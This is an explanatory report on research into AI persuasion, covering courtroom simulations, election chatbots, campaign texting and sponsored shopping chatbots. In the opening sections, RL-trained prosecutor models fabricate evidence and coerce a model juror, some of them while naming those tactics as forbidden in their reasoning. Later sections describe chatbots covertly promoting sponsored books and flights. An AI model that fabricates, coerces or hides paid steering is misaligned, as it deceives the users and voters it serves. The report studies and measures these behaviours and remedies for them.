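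One of the trials was of Francis Smith, who killed Thomas Millwood in Hammersmith in 1804 during a ghost scare. The evidence included weeks of rumours and a relative's warning to Millwood about his white clothes. The prosecutor added a claim that was not in the evidence, that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing.

The researchers tested whether the models could recognise such inventions by asking them whether fabricated claims from different stages of training were true. The inventions became easier to recognise as training went on, but the models became worse at recognising them. The models also made more mistakes when they had to answer in the middle of the trial, as the prosecutor. So a model that fabricates is not always lying in the sense of contradicting something it would otherwise report correctly, and an honesty test that looks only for deliberate lies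 would miss some fabrications.

### Why falsehood paid in court

Across 8,800 simulated trials, misrepresenting the evidence, coercing belief and giving false information were among the strategies most closely associated with convincing a juror, even after the researchers allowed for differences between cases. Some honest strategies, such as appeals to logic, also did well. In the British experiments, by contrast, false claims did not seem to increase persuasion.

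The courtroom setup was unusually favourable to fabrication. The juror could not see the list of evidence, so it could not catch a fabricated item, whereas the British participants already knew something about immigration or the health service. The prosecutor also had a fixed number of true facts, and once it had used them, it could add information only by inventing it. AISI's explanation for the British results applies even more directly here. The juror was also a language model, instructed to revise its beliefs in proportion to the evidence it received. If it treated each new claim as evidence, six fabricated claims would count as six more reasons to convict.

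### Which remedies helped

Wei and colleagues first put definitions of all 42 strategies into the models' instructions and marked 11 of them as forbidden. Before training, this reduced the use of forbidden strategies by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. Showing the models several hundred examples of persuasion without those strategies reduced it further, by up to 45%. The improvement wore off during the reinforcement learning that followed. In some cases a model correctly identified the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning but still used them in its speech to the juror.

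Training the models to recognise fabrications did not help much either. They became almost perfect at it but kept using about as many forbidden strategies as before.

Changing the reward worked better. The researchers had an automated auditor read each trial and deducted 0.3 from the reward for every forbidden strategy it found. Suppose a prosecutor moves a juror from 10% to 96% by fabricating evidence and coercing belief. Its reward is 0.86 − 0.60, or 0.26. An honest prosecutor who moves the same juror only to 60% gets a higher reward, 0.50. The table shows the results after 200 rounds of training with the penalty.

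| Training | Model | Forbidden strategies per trial | Change in juror's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty alone | Smaller | −57% | +27% |
| Penalty alone | Larger | −55% | +26% |
| Penalty after clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | Smaller | −72% | +31% |
| Penalty after clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | Larger | −61% | +49% |

The models still became more persuasive with the penalty, but by much less. Without it, the smaller model's effect on the juror rose by about 76% and the larger one's more than doubled. A company competing for customers or votes would therefore have to give up part of its advantage voluntarily to use the penalty.

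The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. This may be partly because the formula counts each strategy once per trial, so a prosecutor that has invented one piece of evidence can invent five more without increasing the penalty. The same Qwen model also played both the auditor and the juror. Only the auditor could see the list of evidence, but if the model is susceptible to a certain kind of misleading argument, that argument could still convince the juror and go undetected by the auditor.

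### What a simulated listener cannot show

The jurors in the courtroom experiments were language models, and the 0.86 is a number that one model produced in response to another. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that such jurors may not respond as people do. Coercion is the clearest example. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so ordering one to update its belief may well work. Many people would resent the same order, but the prosecutor would never learn this from a juror that doesn't resent it.

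To simulate human stubbornness, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, gave simulated listeners hidden psychological profiles. Some listeners treat an argument as a threat to their identity, for instance, and others resist any kind of pressure. After each turn, the system asked the listener three yes-or-no questions, including whether it felt more open to the proposal than before, and rewarded the model being trained for any shift towards yes. The trained model got full agreement in 52.5% of test conversations, compared with 25.8% for the best untrained model.

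These listeners are more lifelike, but their reactions come partly from rules that the researchers wrote. For example, a listener who hears the same strategy more than twice without being moved becomes permanently immune to it. The rule has a respectable basis in psychology, but the researchers chose the threshold themselves, just as Simulmatics chose the rules in its model. A persuader trained on such listeners learns the rules, and only an experiment on people can show whether the rules are right. None of the three questions was about whether the listener felt pressured, which a person might consider most important.

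Simulations do show what a reward encourages. A model rewarded for changing beliefs, regardless of how it changes them, can learn to fabricate without anyone asking it to. That finding is about the persuader, so it depends less on how realistic the juror is, although the prosecutor might have learned different habits if the juror had been able to check the evidence.

Measuring real people, as the British study did, avoids most, but not all, of these problems. Unlike simulated jurors, who have to stay for all three turns, the British participants could leave early, but they were taking a paid survey. The conversations that changed opinions most were long and full of facts, and AISI considers it unclear whether people would choose to have such political conversations with a chatbot in ordinary life.

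## From survey answers to action: election experiments, donations and the 2026 midterms

In the British experiments, people rated policies in a paid survey, but a campaign needs people to vote, sign something or give money. Since late 2025 researchers have measured whether chatbots can get people to sign or donate, but for votes they still rely on what people say they will do.

### Candidates in three countries

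Most Americans had firm opinions of Donald Trump by 2024, so voters in that year's election were hard to persuade. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, tested chatbots that argued for Trump or for Kamala Harris. They asked 2,306 US citizens how likely they were to vote for each candidate, then randomly assigned each person to one of the chatbots, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. The researchers instructed the chatbots to be respectful and factual and to acknowledge the person's views. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, Nature Asia (2025) reports.

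Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot. This was roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the shifts before their 2025 elections averaged about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. The largest shift was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics.

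The ballot measure result fits the pattern from ordinary campaigns, which persuade people more easily in referendums than in general elections. Canada and Poland were also holding general elections, though, so something else must explain why people there moved more than Americans did. Canadians and Poles may have known the candidates less well or felt less attached to a party, but the experiments didn't test this.

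*Nature* published its referees' reports on an earlier draft, which covered only the American experiments. In that draft, voting intentions also moved by a few points, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. One referee noted that the researchers had not measured any real behaviour, such as turnout. Another pointed out that a Trump supporter who goes from 100 to 98 has barely changed their view, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint of the scale.

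The chatbot supporting Trump made more inaccurate claims than the one supporting Harris, although both had instructions to be factual. Vargiu and Nai describe a similar imbalance between right-wing and left-wing positions more generally. The referees' reports mention that accuracy did not correlate with persuasiveness. This agrees with the British finding that false claims were probably a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause.

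### Getting people to sign

Hackenburg and colleagues measured political actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in September 2025 and March 2026. Participants spent about seven minutes talking to a chatbot about a real petition, such as one to restrict facial recognition or to end the suffering of mother pigs. The researchers instructed the chatbot to get people to sign without revealing that aim. A control group chatted about neutral topics such as recycling instead.

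To count as having signed the petition, participants had to go to a separate web page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind it and press a button. They could give up at any point. They could also direct money to the organisation.

| Action | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Signed the petition, 2025 | 12.8 |
| Signed the petition, 2026 | 19.7 |
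| Kept a donation with the organisation instead of switching it to another charity, 2025 | 11.3 |
| Gave the organisation a 25p donation that the researchers provided, 2026 | 6.1 |
| Share of their own bonus donated, 2025 | 4.9 |

The chatbot's effect on giving was smallest, at about 8p per person, when people were giving away their own money. Signing required them only to give up some privacy and accept future emails, and they did it moments after being asked. Still, giving a campaign group an email address is a bigger step than answering a researcher's survey question.

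### Tuning on the wrong target

The researchers then compared different versions of the chatbot to see whether the ones that changed attitudes most also got the most signatures. The correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

Those correlations are too imprecise to support firm conclusions. With only eight strategies, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. Part of the difference between any two strategies is also due to chance, which pulls a correlation towards zero.

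The comparison of instructions is better evidence. Earlier work on attitudes had recommended telling the chatbot to give people information about the issue or the organisation. In the first experiment, information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other instructions, but it raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the others. In the second experiment, it produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies.

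The two effects also occurred mostly in different people. Attitudes changed mainly among those who had not supported the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported it. Facts about pig farming may win over a sceptic, but someone who already agrees needs a push to act. The second-best strategy was to help people plan when, where and how to act.

The 2026 results show what a campaign could lose by tuning on attitudes. The table gives the expected number of extra signatures from 1,000 conversations.

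| How the campaign chooses among the eight strategies | Extra signatures |
|---|---|
| Picks information about the issue, because of its record on attitudes | 162 |
| Picks one at random | About 197 |
| Picks the strategy that got the most signatures in the test | 237 |

The figure of 237 is probably a little too high, because the winner of a test usually had some luck. But the campaign that relied on attitudes would have done better choosing at random. If the same were true of individual replies, a reward model trained on opinion change would add few signatures, however well it predicted opinions.

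This is only partly reassuring, because the attitude-based choice still got 162 people to sign. Some of the strategies hardly changed support for the petition (the smallest effect was 0.02 SD), yet all eight raised signing by at least 16 points. A safety tester who measured only attitudes could therefore pass a chatbot that gets one person in six to act.

A system tuned on attitudes might be better at winning over opponents than at raising turnout, because changing someone's choice of candidate is closer to changing an attitude, while getting a sympathiser to the polls is like getting a signature. However, none of these experiments recorded a vote.

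### Against debaters and canvassers

A chatbot that can persuade people is a new problem only if it does more than the people campaigns already employ. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. In the three experiments on attitudes, participants rated British policies before and after discussing them.

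The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table gives effects in points on a 0-to-100 scale.

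| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Members of the public who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. They could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

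A human debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. The researchers therefore tested a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words. Its effect was 4.2 points smaller, exactly equal to that of the coached debaters. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

So the AI won by saying more in the same conversation. The test changed length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects, but the fall in claims suggests that length mattered. The humans also could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A volunteer with good prepared answers would be quicker than these debaters, so the AI's lead could be smaller in a real campaign.

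Instructing a model to rely on information doesn't always make it more persuasive, either. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave four models the same instruction. It made little difference to three of them and cut GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17 percentage points to 13.

Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, whereas in the earlier study of commercial models, an inaccurate claim added almost no persuasion. Neither study randomly varied whether a claim was true, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

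### Real money, and ten months later

For the fourth experiment, the researchers used Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. Participants received a £1 bonus. After talking with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, they could donate any part of it. The researchers instructed the AI to explain what a donation achieves because that strategy had worked on political actions.

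Compared with a control group, people gave about 7p more after talking to a canvasser and 21p more after talking to the AI. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, although it also persuaded more people to give something. The canvassers had to work in writing, and people were giving from a £1 windfall, which is easier than agreeing to the monthly direct debit a charity would usually prefer.

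In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. They had not originally planned this follow-up, but it covers a much longer period than earlier ones. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

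The 1.9 points are evidence that people weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few would keep that up for ten months. They also mean that a single conversation in January does little for a campaign by November.

### What a persuaded voter costs

In the experiments, researchers paid people to talk to the chatbots, so the results leave out the cost of getting people to start a conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to include that cost in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They first compared chatbots with campaign videos in a survey and found them about equally persuasive. On one immigration policy, both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about five points remained a month later. The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, and divided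 the cost of a conversation by those five points.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

(The published version gives the highest chatbot figure as $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*.)

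Chatbots look cheaper here mainly because Chen and colleagues assumed that a video would keep only 1% of its survey effect in real life, while a chatbot would keep all of its effect. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The median was 14%, which would bring the cost of persuading someone by video down to about $7. The researchers acknowledge that they treated the two methods unevenly, and that people who chatted through the survey panel seemed more willing to engage than those who came from Meta.

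A "persuaded voter" in these calculations is also someone who now supports a policy on immigrants' college fees, and who may not vote any differently.

Newer chatbots are more persuasive. In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le found that four models raised support for the same policy by 20 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. That would lower the cost per person, but campaigns would still have to find people to talk to. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering a dollar, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. A YouTube campaign could reach 42 million people in a month.

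### Text messages in the midterms

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, some American campaigns tried to start conversations with voters by text message. A Republican strategist told NPR that a person usually writes the first text and a chatbot takes over if the voter answers (*Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, 2026). Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but used it because it could make more voters feel that someone had listened to them (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*).

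Wisconsin Public Radio reports that in the 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court election, a group supporting Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided, and only about 0.9% of them, just over 10,000, responded. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign that got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted.

Vector Political, which sells the service, told NPR that its response rate was higher, at 5% to 10%, and that 10% to 20% of those who responded exchanged ten or more texts. It also said it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. These figures are compatible if the company counts only the longer exchanges as conversations, but as a vendor it has an obvious reason to choose the more flattering number.

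If all 10,000 people who responded to the Wisconsin texts had a real conversation, and five in a hundred changed their vote, Taylor gained roughly 500 votes. She gained about 1,300 if we use the immediate effect of 13 points, which may be fairer for a conversation a few days before an election. Both figures are probably too high, because some people will have replied only to complain. Even 500 votes would be just one for every 2,200 people texted, or about 0.05 percentage points. An experiment would need about 16 million people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect that small.

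Ordinary text messages may have a larger effect. In the 2018 midterms, campaign texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points compared with a group that received none, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds*. The two effects are on different outcomes, but the comparison suggests that a plain message sent to everyone can have more effect than very persuasive conversations with one person in a hundred.

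NPR reports that the chatbots record what each voter wants, which a plain reminder can't do, and that campaigns use the answers to shape later messages. A voter who asks about taxes has in effect answered a survey question for the campaign without being asked to take part in research.

Whether voters know they are talking to a machine depends on the campaign. The Wisconsin chatbot introduced itself as a virtual assistant, and North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose the use of a bot in the first message. Elsewhere, a bot trained to sound like the candidate may not identify itself as a bot. The companies told NPR that their clients are reluctant to go public, partly because they don't know how voters would react.

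### Shaping what chatbots answer

Voters who ask a chatbot about an election start the conversation themselves, so a campaign doesn't have to persuade them to. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) reports that voters now ask candidates whether what ChatGPT told them is true. Some campaigns use a tool called Campsight to monitor the answers that ChatGPT and Google's AI give about them.

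Campaigns also try to change chatbots' answers. Chatbots often search the web before replying, so campaigns have replaced short policy statements on their websites with detailed positions and question-and-answer pages. WTOP reports that the wording then turns up in chatbots' answers. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that advised campaigns to begin their pages with a problem, as a voter's question to a chatbot would. The study also found that chatbots frequently cited YouTube clips of old interviews. NOTUS looked for similar tools among right-leaning organisations but found none.

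This is a tuning loop that measures a chatbot's answers instead of voters' attitudes. A campaign can rewrite a page, ask the chatbot a hundred questions, and check whether the page's wording appears in the answers, all without paying survey respondents. This doesn't show whether the new answers change anyone's mind, and no published study seems to have measured that.

A campaign's words can reach voters in what looks like a neutral summary, so even those who distrust the campaign may not discount them. A link to the campaign's page would help voters who click it. Outsiders can detect this more easily than most hidden persuasion, because they can ask the AI the same question and compare its answer with the candidate's website.

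There is also a good argument for letting campaigns do this. A candidate's own site is a proper source for the candidate's positions, and chatbots do worse without current sources. Monitoring of the 2026 California primary found that models searching the web kept up with the race. Without a search, some discussed a prominent candidate's 2020 presidential campaign and did not mention that he was now running for governor (Higher Ground Labs, *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026*, 2026). About a third of voters trusted information from candidates more than information from AI, and another third trusted neither.

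Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments in which nearly 2,900 unaffiliated voters under 35 could discuss their priorities with a chatbot that explained the parties' positions. The researchers found large gains in what participants knew. A campaign that got its own phrasing into such a tool would reach voters who have not yet chosen a party.

### What the election results can rule out

Two weeks after the midterms, Tadepalli argued that the results showed no sign of AI persuasion. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans responsible for about 90% of the spending. If AI messages had changed many minds, he reasoned, voters should have swung late to the Republicans, and the polls should have partly missed it. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

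That is good evidence that AI did not produce a large late swing. If the advertisements had given Republicans five points after the last polls, something else would have had to move voters about nine points the other way. But the results are compatible with almost any smaller effect.

In a state with three million voters, the 500 votes estimated for the Wisconsin texts would be 0.02% of the total. Even a chatbot that persuaded half of the 10,000 people who replied would gain 5,000 votes, or 0.17%. A polling error of four points would hide either effect. The result is therefore very weak evidence about how persuasive the chatbot is, because so few people talked to it.

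The comparison with the polls has other limits. Any effect that came before the last polls would appear in both the polls and the result, so comparing them would miss it. Gains on the two sides could also cancel out. Republicans adopted AI faster, and Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that they used simulated voters to test advertisements, but Democrats had chatbots that texted voters and tools for tracking chatbot answers. Most of the spending Tadepalli cites was on advertisements made with AI, while the experiments that worry people were about conversations. An advertisement made with AI may cost less to produce but work no better than any other.

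Tadepalli also argues that people in experiments have already agreed to pay attention, whereas a real campaign must first get voters' attention. The response rates support him much better than the election results do.

A campaign could find out more by texting a random half of its list. Turnout is public record, so the campaign could check whether more people in that half had voted. Ballots are secret, so to learn how people voted it would have to survey both halves afterwards, or assign whole precincts at random and compare the official counts.

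## Hidden product promotion by shopping chatbots

A shop records every sale, so a company that wants its chatbot to sell more can try two versions and keep the one that sells more. This avoids the cost of a survey and the gap between what people say and what they do. A political campaign can't do the same with votes because it can't see how anyone voted.

The best evidence on how well this could work comes from the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. The researchers told ordinary models to promote certain books and counted how many people chose them. They did not tune the models, so the results show how well a seller could do before any tuning.

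### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its Free and low-cost Go plans. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the ad service, which was available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

OpenAI matches advertisements in ChatGPT to the topic of a conversation and to the user's past chats, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The company promises to label them, show them apart from the answer, keep them from influencing it, and keep them away from topics such as health and politics. The target is sales, since *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that advertisers can send OpenAI data on who went on to buy and that the company is exploring regional experiments to measure how many extra sales the advertisements bring.

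A labelled box beside an answer is very different from a chatbot that argues for a product. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights objects that users can't check whether the answers have also shifted, and doubts that advertisers will be satisfied with a box. This is a concern about what might happen and isn't evidence that OpenAI has broken its promise. But the promise covers only ChatGPT. Retailers such as Amazon and Walmart run their own shopping chatbots and would prefer to sell some products over others.

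### The book experiment

In January and February 2026, Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. One group used a search page. The others used a chatbot running on one of five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each time someone asked for suggestions, the chatbot showed five books that fitted the request. The computer had picked one of the five at random as "sponsored", so it was no better or worse than the others on average, and people choosing blindly would have picked it 20% of the time.

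| Condition | How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Top of each results page, no label | 22.4% |
| Chat placement | Shown first, with the catalogue's own description | 26.8% |
| Persuasion | Chatbot pushed them hard in its own words, without disclosing the sponsorship | 61.2% |
| Persuasion with labels | The same, but with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
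| Subtle persuasion | As in plain persuasion, but with instructions to avoid suspicion | 40.7% |

Chat placement is a better comparison than the search page, because those readers also used a chatbot and because placement on the search page had no detectable effect. Persuasion raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points over chat placement, where 73.2% had chosen something else. The formula used earlier for Fox News gives a persuasion rate of 34.4 / 73.2, or 47%. The rate for clothing catalogues was 4% to 7%, but people who received a catalogue still had to be persuaded to buy something, whereas these readers had already agreed to pick a book.

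The researchers found no reliable differences between the five models, so the result doesn't depend on one company's product.

### Underselling the alternatives

The chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly and often explained why the books suited the reader's tastes, but they rarely made outright false claims. They also played down unsponsored books, adding caveats to them 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones and giving them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often.

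Conversations with more of these caveats and flat descriptions were more likely to end with the person choosing a sponsored book. Lavish praise showed no such link, perhaps because nearly every sponsored book got it. The researchers didn't randomise the tactics, so they can't say which ones changed people's choices.

In the political experiments, the most persuasive chatbots made many factual claims and got a lot of them wrong. A fact-checker would find much less to object to in the book conversations. To spot the slant, a reader would have to notice that the chatbot was lukewarm about four books out of five, and someone who hasn't read those books can't tell whether the lukewarm descriptions are fair.

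### Who noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes marked the books they thought the system had favoured. The researchers scored detection as the share of a person's marked books that were sponsored, and gave a zero to anyone who reported no bias.

| Condition | Reported bias | Correct share of the books they marked | Detection score |
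|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Subtle persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The score is roughly the product of the two columns before it. For subtle persuasion, 14.6% of 68% is 9.9%, and the small difference from 9.5% comes from averaging over five models. If the people who suspected something had marked only sponsored books, the score would have risen only to 14.6%. If everyone had been suspicious and had marked books as accurately as those people did, it would have been 68%. The 68% is likely too high, because people who become suspicious unprompted are probably more observant than most. Still, the main problem is clearly that most people don't suspect anything.

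When the chatbot used subtle persuasion, 14.6% of users reported bias, but that figure overstates how many people the persuasion alerted. About 11% reported bias when the chatbot had only put a sponsored book first, and they mostly marked the wrong books. The difference of about four points could be due to chance.

The steering didn't make shopping less pleasant either. Readers rated their experience 4.16 out of 5 both with chat placement and with persuasion, compared with 3.85 for the search page, so a company that tracked only customer satisfaction would see no reason to stop.

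People are far better at spotting hidden promotion when they can compare replies. For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 young adults 11 pairs of chatbot replies, with one manipulative reply in each pair. In one scenario, a user asks what colour of light helps with sleep, and the manipulative reply adds a list of lamps to buy. Thirty-one of the 34 recognised this as manipulative, and only one of them preferred it to the neutral reply. Only 17 recognised excessive flattery as manipulative, and only 19 recognised a needlessly long answer, since people often mistook these for politeness or thoroughness.

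The interviewers had asked directly about manipulation, and the user in the lamp scenario had not asked for products. The book shoppers, however, had asked for recommendations and had no neutral reply to compare them with, so a chatbot's claim that a novel was perfect for someone with their tastes would have looked like good service.

### What hiding cost the seller

Compared with plain persuasion, instructing the chatbot to avoid suspicion cut the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 20.5 points and lowered the detection score from 17.9% to 9.5%. Plain persuasion also concealed the sponsorship, but its instructions didn't ask the chatbot to be subtle.

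Subtle persuasion was about as detectable as plain persuasion for the amount of steering it did, so it seems to have been mostly a weaker version of the same thing. Compared with chat placement, plain persuasion moved 34.4 more readers in every hundred to a sponsored book and raised the detection score by 14.3 points, or 2.4 readers per point. Subtle persuasion moved 13.8 more readers in every hundred and raised the score by 5.9 points, or 2.3 readers per point.

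In the plain persuasion version, the chatbots' descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer than those of other books. In the subtle version, where the chatbots were instructed to keep the lengths similar, the gap was 29 words, and they tailored their praise to the reader less. Together, the measured differences in tactics and style accounted for more than 90% of the subtle version's loss of persuasiveness. A system tuned on both sales and complaints might find a better compromise than this one instruction did, but the experiment didn't test that.

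### Why labels did little

Labels and a warning lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, so the difference could be due to chance, but the labels and warning may be moderately useful. The researchers tested them on newly recruited people two weeks after testing persuasion alone, which makes the comparison slightly less secure.

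Only 39.9% of the people shown the labels reported any bias. Some of the others may have noticed the labels but not thought of an open advertisement as bias, so this figure may understate how many knew about the sponsorship. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people registered the label but didn't connect it with what the chatbot was telling them. The label was on the sponsored book, while much of the steering was in the descriptions of the other four. Some chatbots presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

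A label also gives the reader no reason to think that another book would be better. Warnings about microtargeting had a similar weakness. Ignoring the labels was reasonable in this experiment, because the computer had chosen the sponsored books at random, but it would be less reasonable in a real shop, where a sponsor may be paying to sell something overpriced. Consumer rules often rely on disclosure, which these results suggest is a weak protection when the advertisement is part of the advice.

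### A book or a dollar

Once they had chosen, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet only about 35% kept theirs. (For logistical reasons the researchers later paid them the price of the book rather than sending it, but nobody knew that during the experiment.)

People the chatbot had tried to persuade kept their books about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. But the chatbot may just have moved people from one decent book to another, since the catalogue came from lists of readers' favourites and all five suggestions were meant to fit the request.

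The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books had been sponsored, and offered the dollar again. Of the 152 people who had kept their book after plain persuasion, 26 (17%) now took the money, compared with 10 of the 133 (8%) who had kept theirs after using the search page. People in the labelled group changed their minds about as often as the others exposed to persuasion, so they evidently learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

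Most people therefore stood by their choice, but the offer was a poor test of regret because it only showed whether they valued the book at more than a dollar. People who now wished they had chosen a different book could not switch, and missing the better choice is the main harm that steering does to shoppers.

### What carries over

The stakes were low, since most participants preferred a dollar to the book. People may check more carefully when they are buying a laptop or a pension. The researchers also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, which real customers could do. But a real seller could match sponsored products to each customer, which might make the steering stronger. The experiment covered only one kind of product, and it lasted one session, so it can't show whether customers would become wary over time.

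A seller could easily measure an effect this large. With only about 30 customers in each group, it would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between plain persuasion and chat placement. Lewis and Rao's retailers would have needed vastly larger groups because they were measuring spending rather than which book someone picked. Smaller differences take more data to detect. Telling a version that succeeds 61% of the time from one that succeeds 63% takes about 9,200 customers for each, which a large online shop could get quickly.

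The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to political attitudes, because many people already have firm views about immigration or a president, but few have one about a novel they have never heard of. The same method could be used on political topics, since a chatbot can describe a policy unenthusiastically as easily as it can a book. A separate test is needed to find out whether users would notice.

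### Asking for a comparison

Shoppers may be able to protect themselves from hidden promotion without noticing it. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models as assistants on a travel site. The site's instructions favoured certain airlines, and the model had to recommend either a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar unsponsored one for $500 to $700. The researchers then added a short request to the user's message. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

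| Added request | Ten open models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Asking for a table almost eliminated the steering, although one small model still recommended the sponsored flight 8% of the time. Another language model judged the replies, and the open models' steering rate without the table request ranged from 47% to 71% depending on the judge. With the request, the rate was below 2% for every judge.

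The table itself may have helped little. The request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone worked nearly as well in the open models. Maier and colleagues didn't test a table without that instruction. A price rule works for flights because the shopper can state it before seeing the options. Such a rule would be much less useful for choosing a novel, where the chatbot would have to fill the table with its own descriptions.

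No human shoppers took part either, so the study can't show how many people would remember to ask. It does suggest that always asking for a comparison is a useful habit, because shoppers don't need to suspect the chatbot first. The user's request for a table also worked better than a change to the site's own instructions. Telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer reduced its sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, while the table request reduced them to zero.

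Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. In another test, the models had instructions to promote payday lenders, which offer short, expensive loans, and the user described being in financial trouble. The two OpenAI models, both old by now, mentioned the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted any mention as promotion, even a warning against the lenders. They checked 30 replies and estimated that this inflated the figures by less than 2%, but 30 replies are too few to be sure.

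They argue that asking for a comparison wouldn't help here, because someone in distress is in no position to shop around. They didn't test any of the added requests in this case, but the argument is plausible. A neutral table of three payday lenders would help the user find the cheapest, when the better advice might be not to borrow from any of them.

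## An eight-week field test of covert political persuasion

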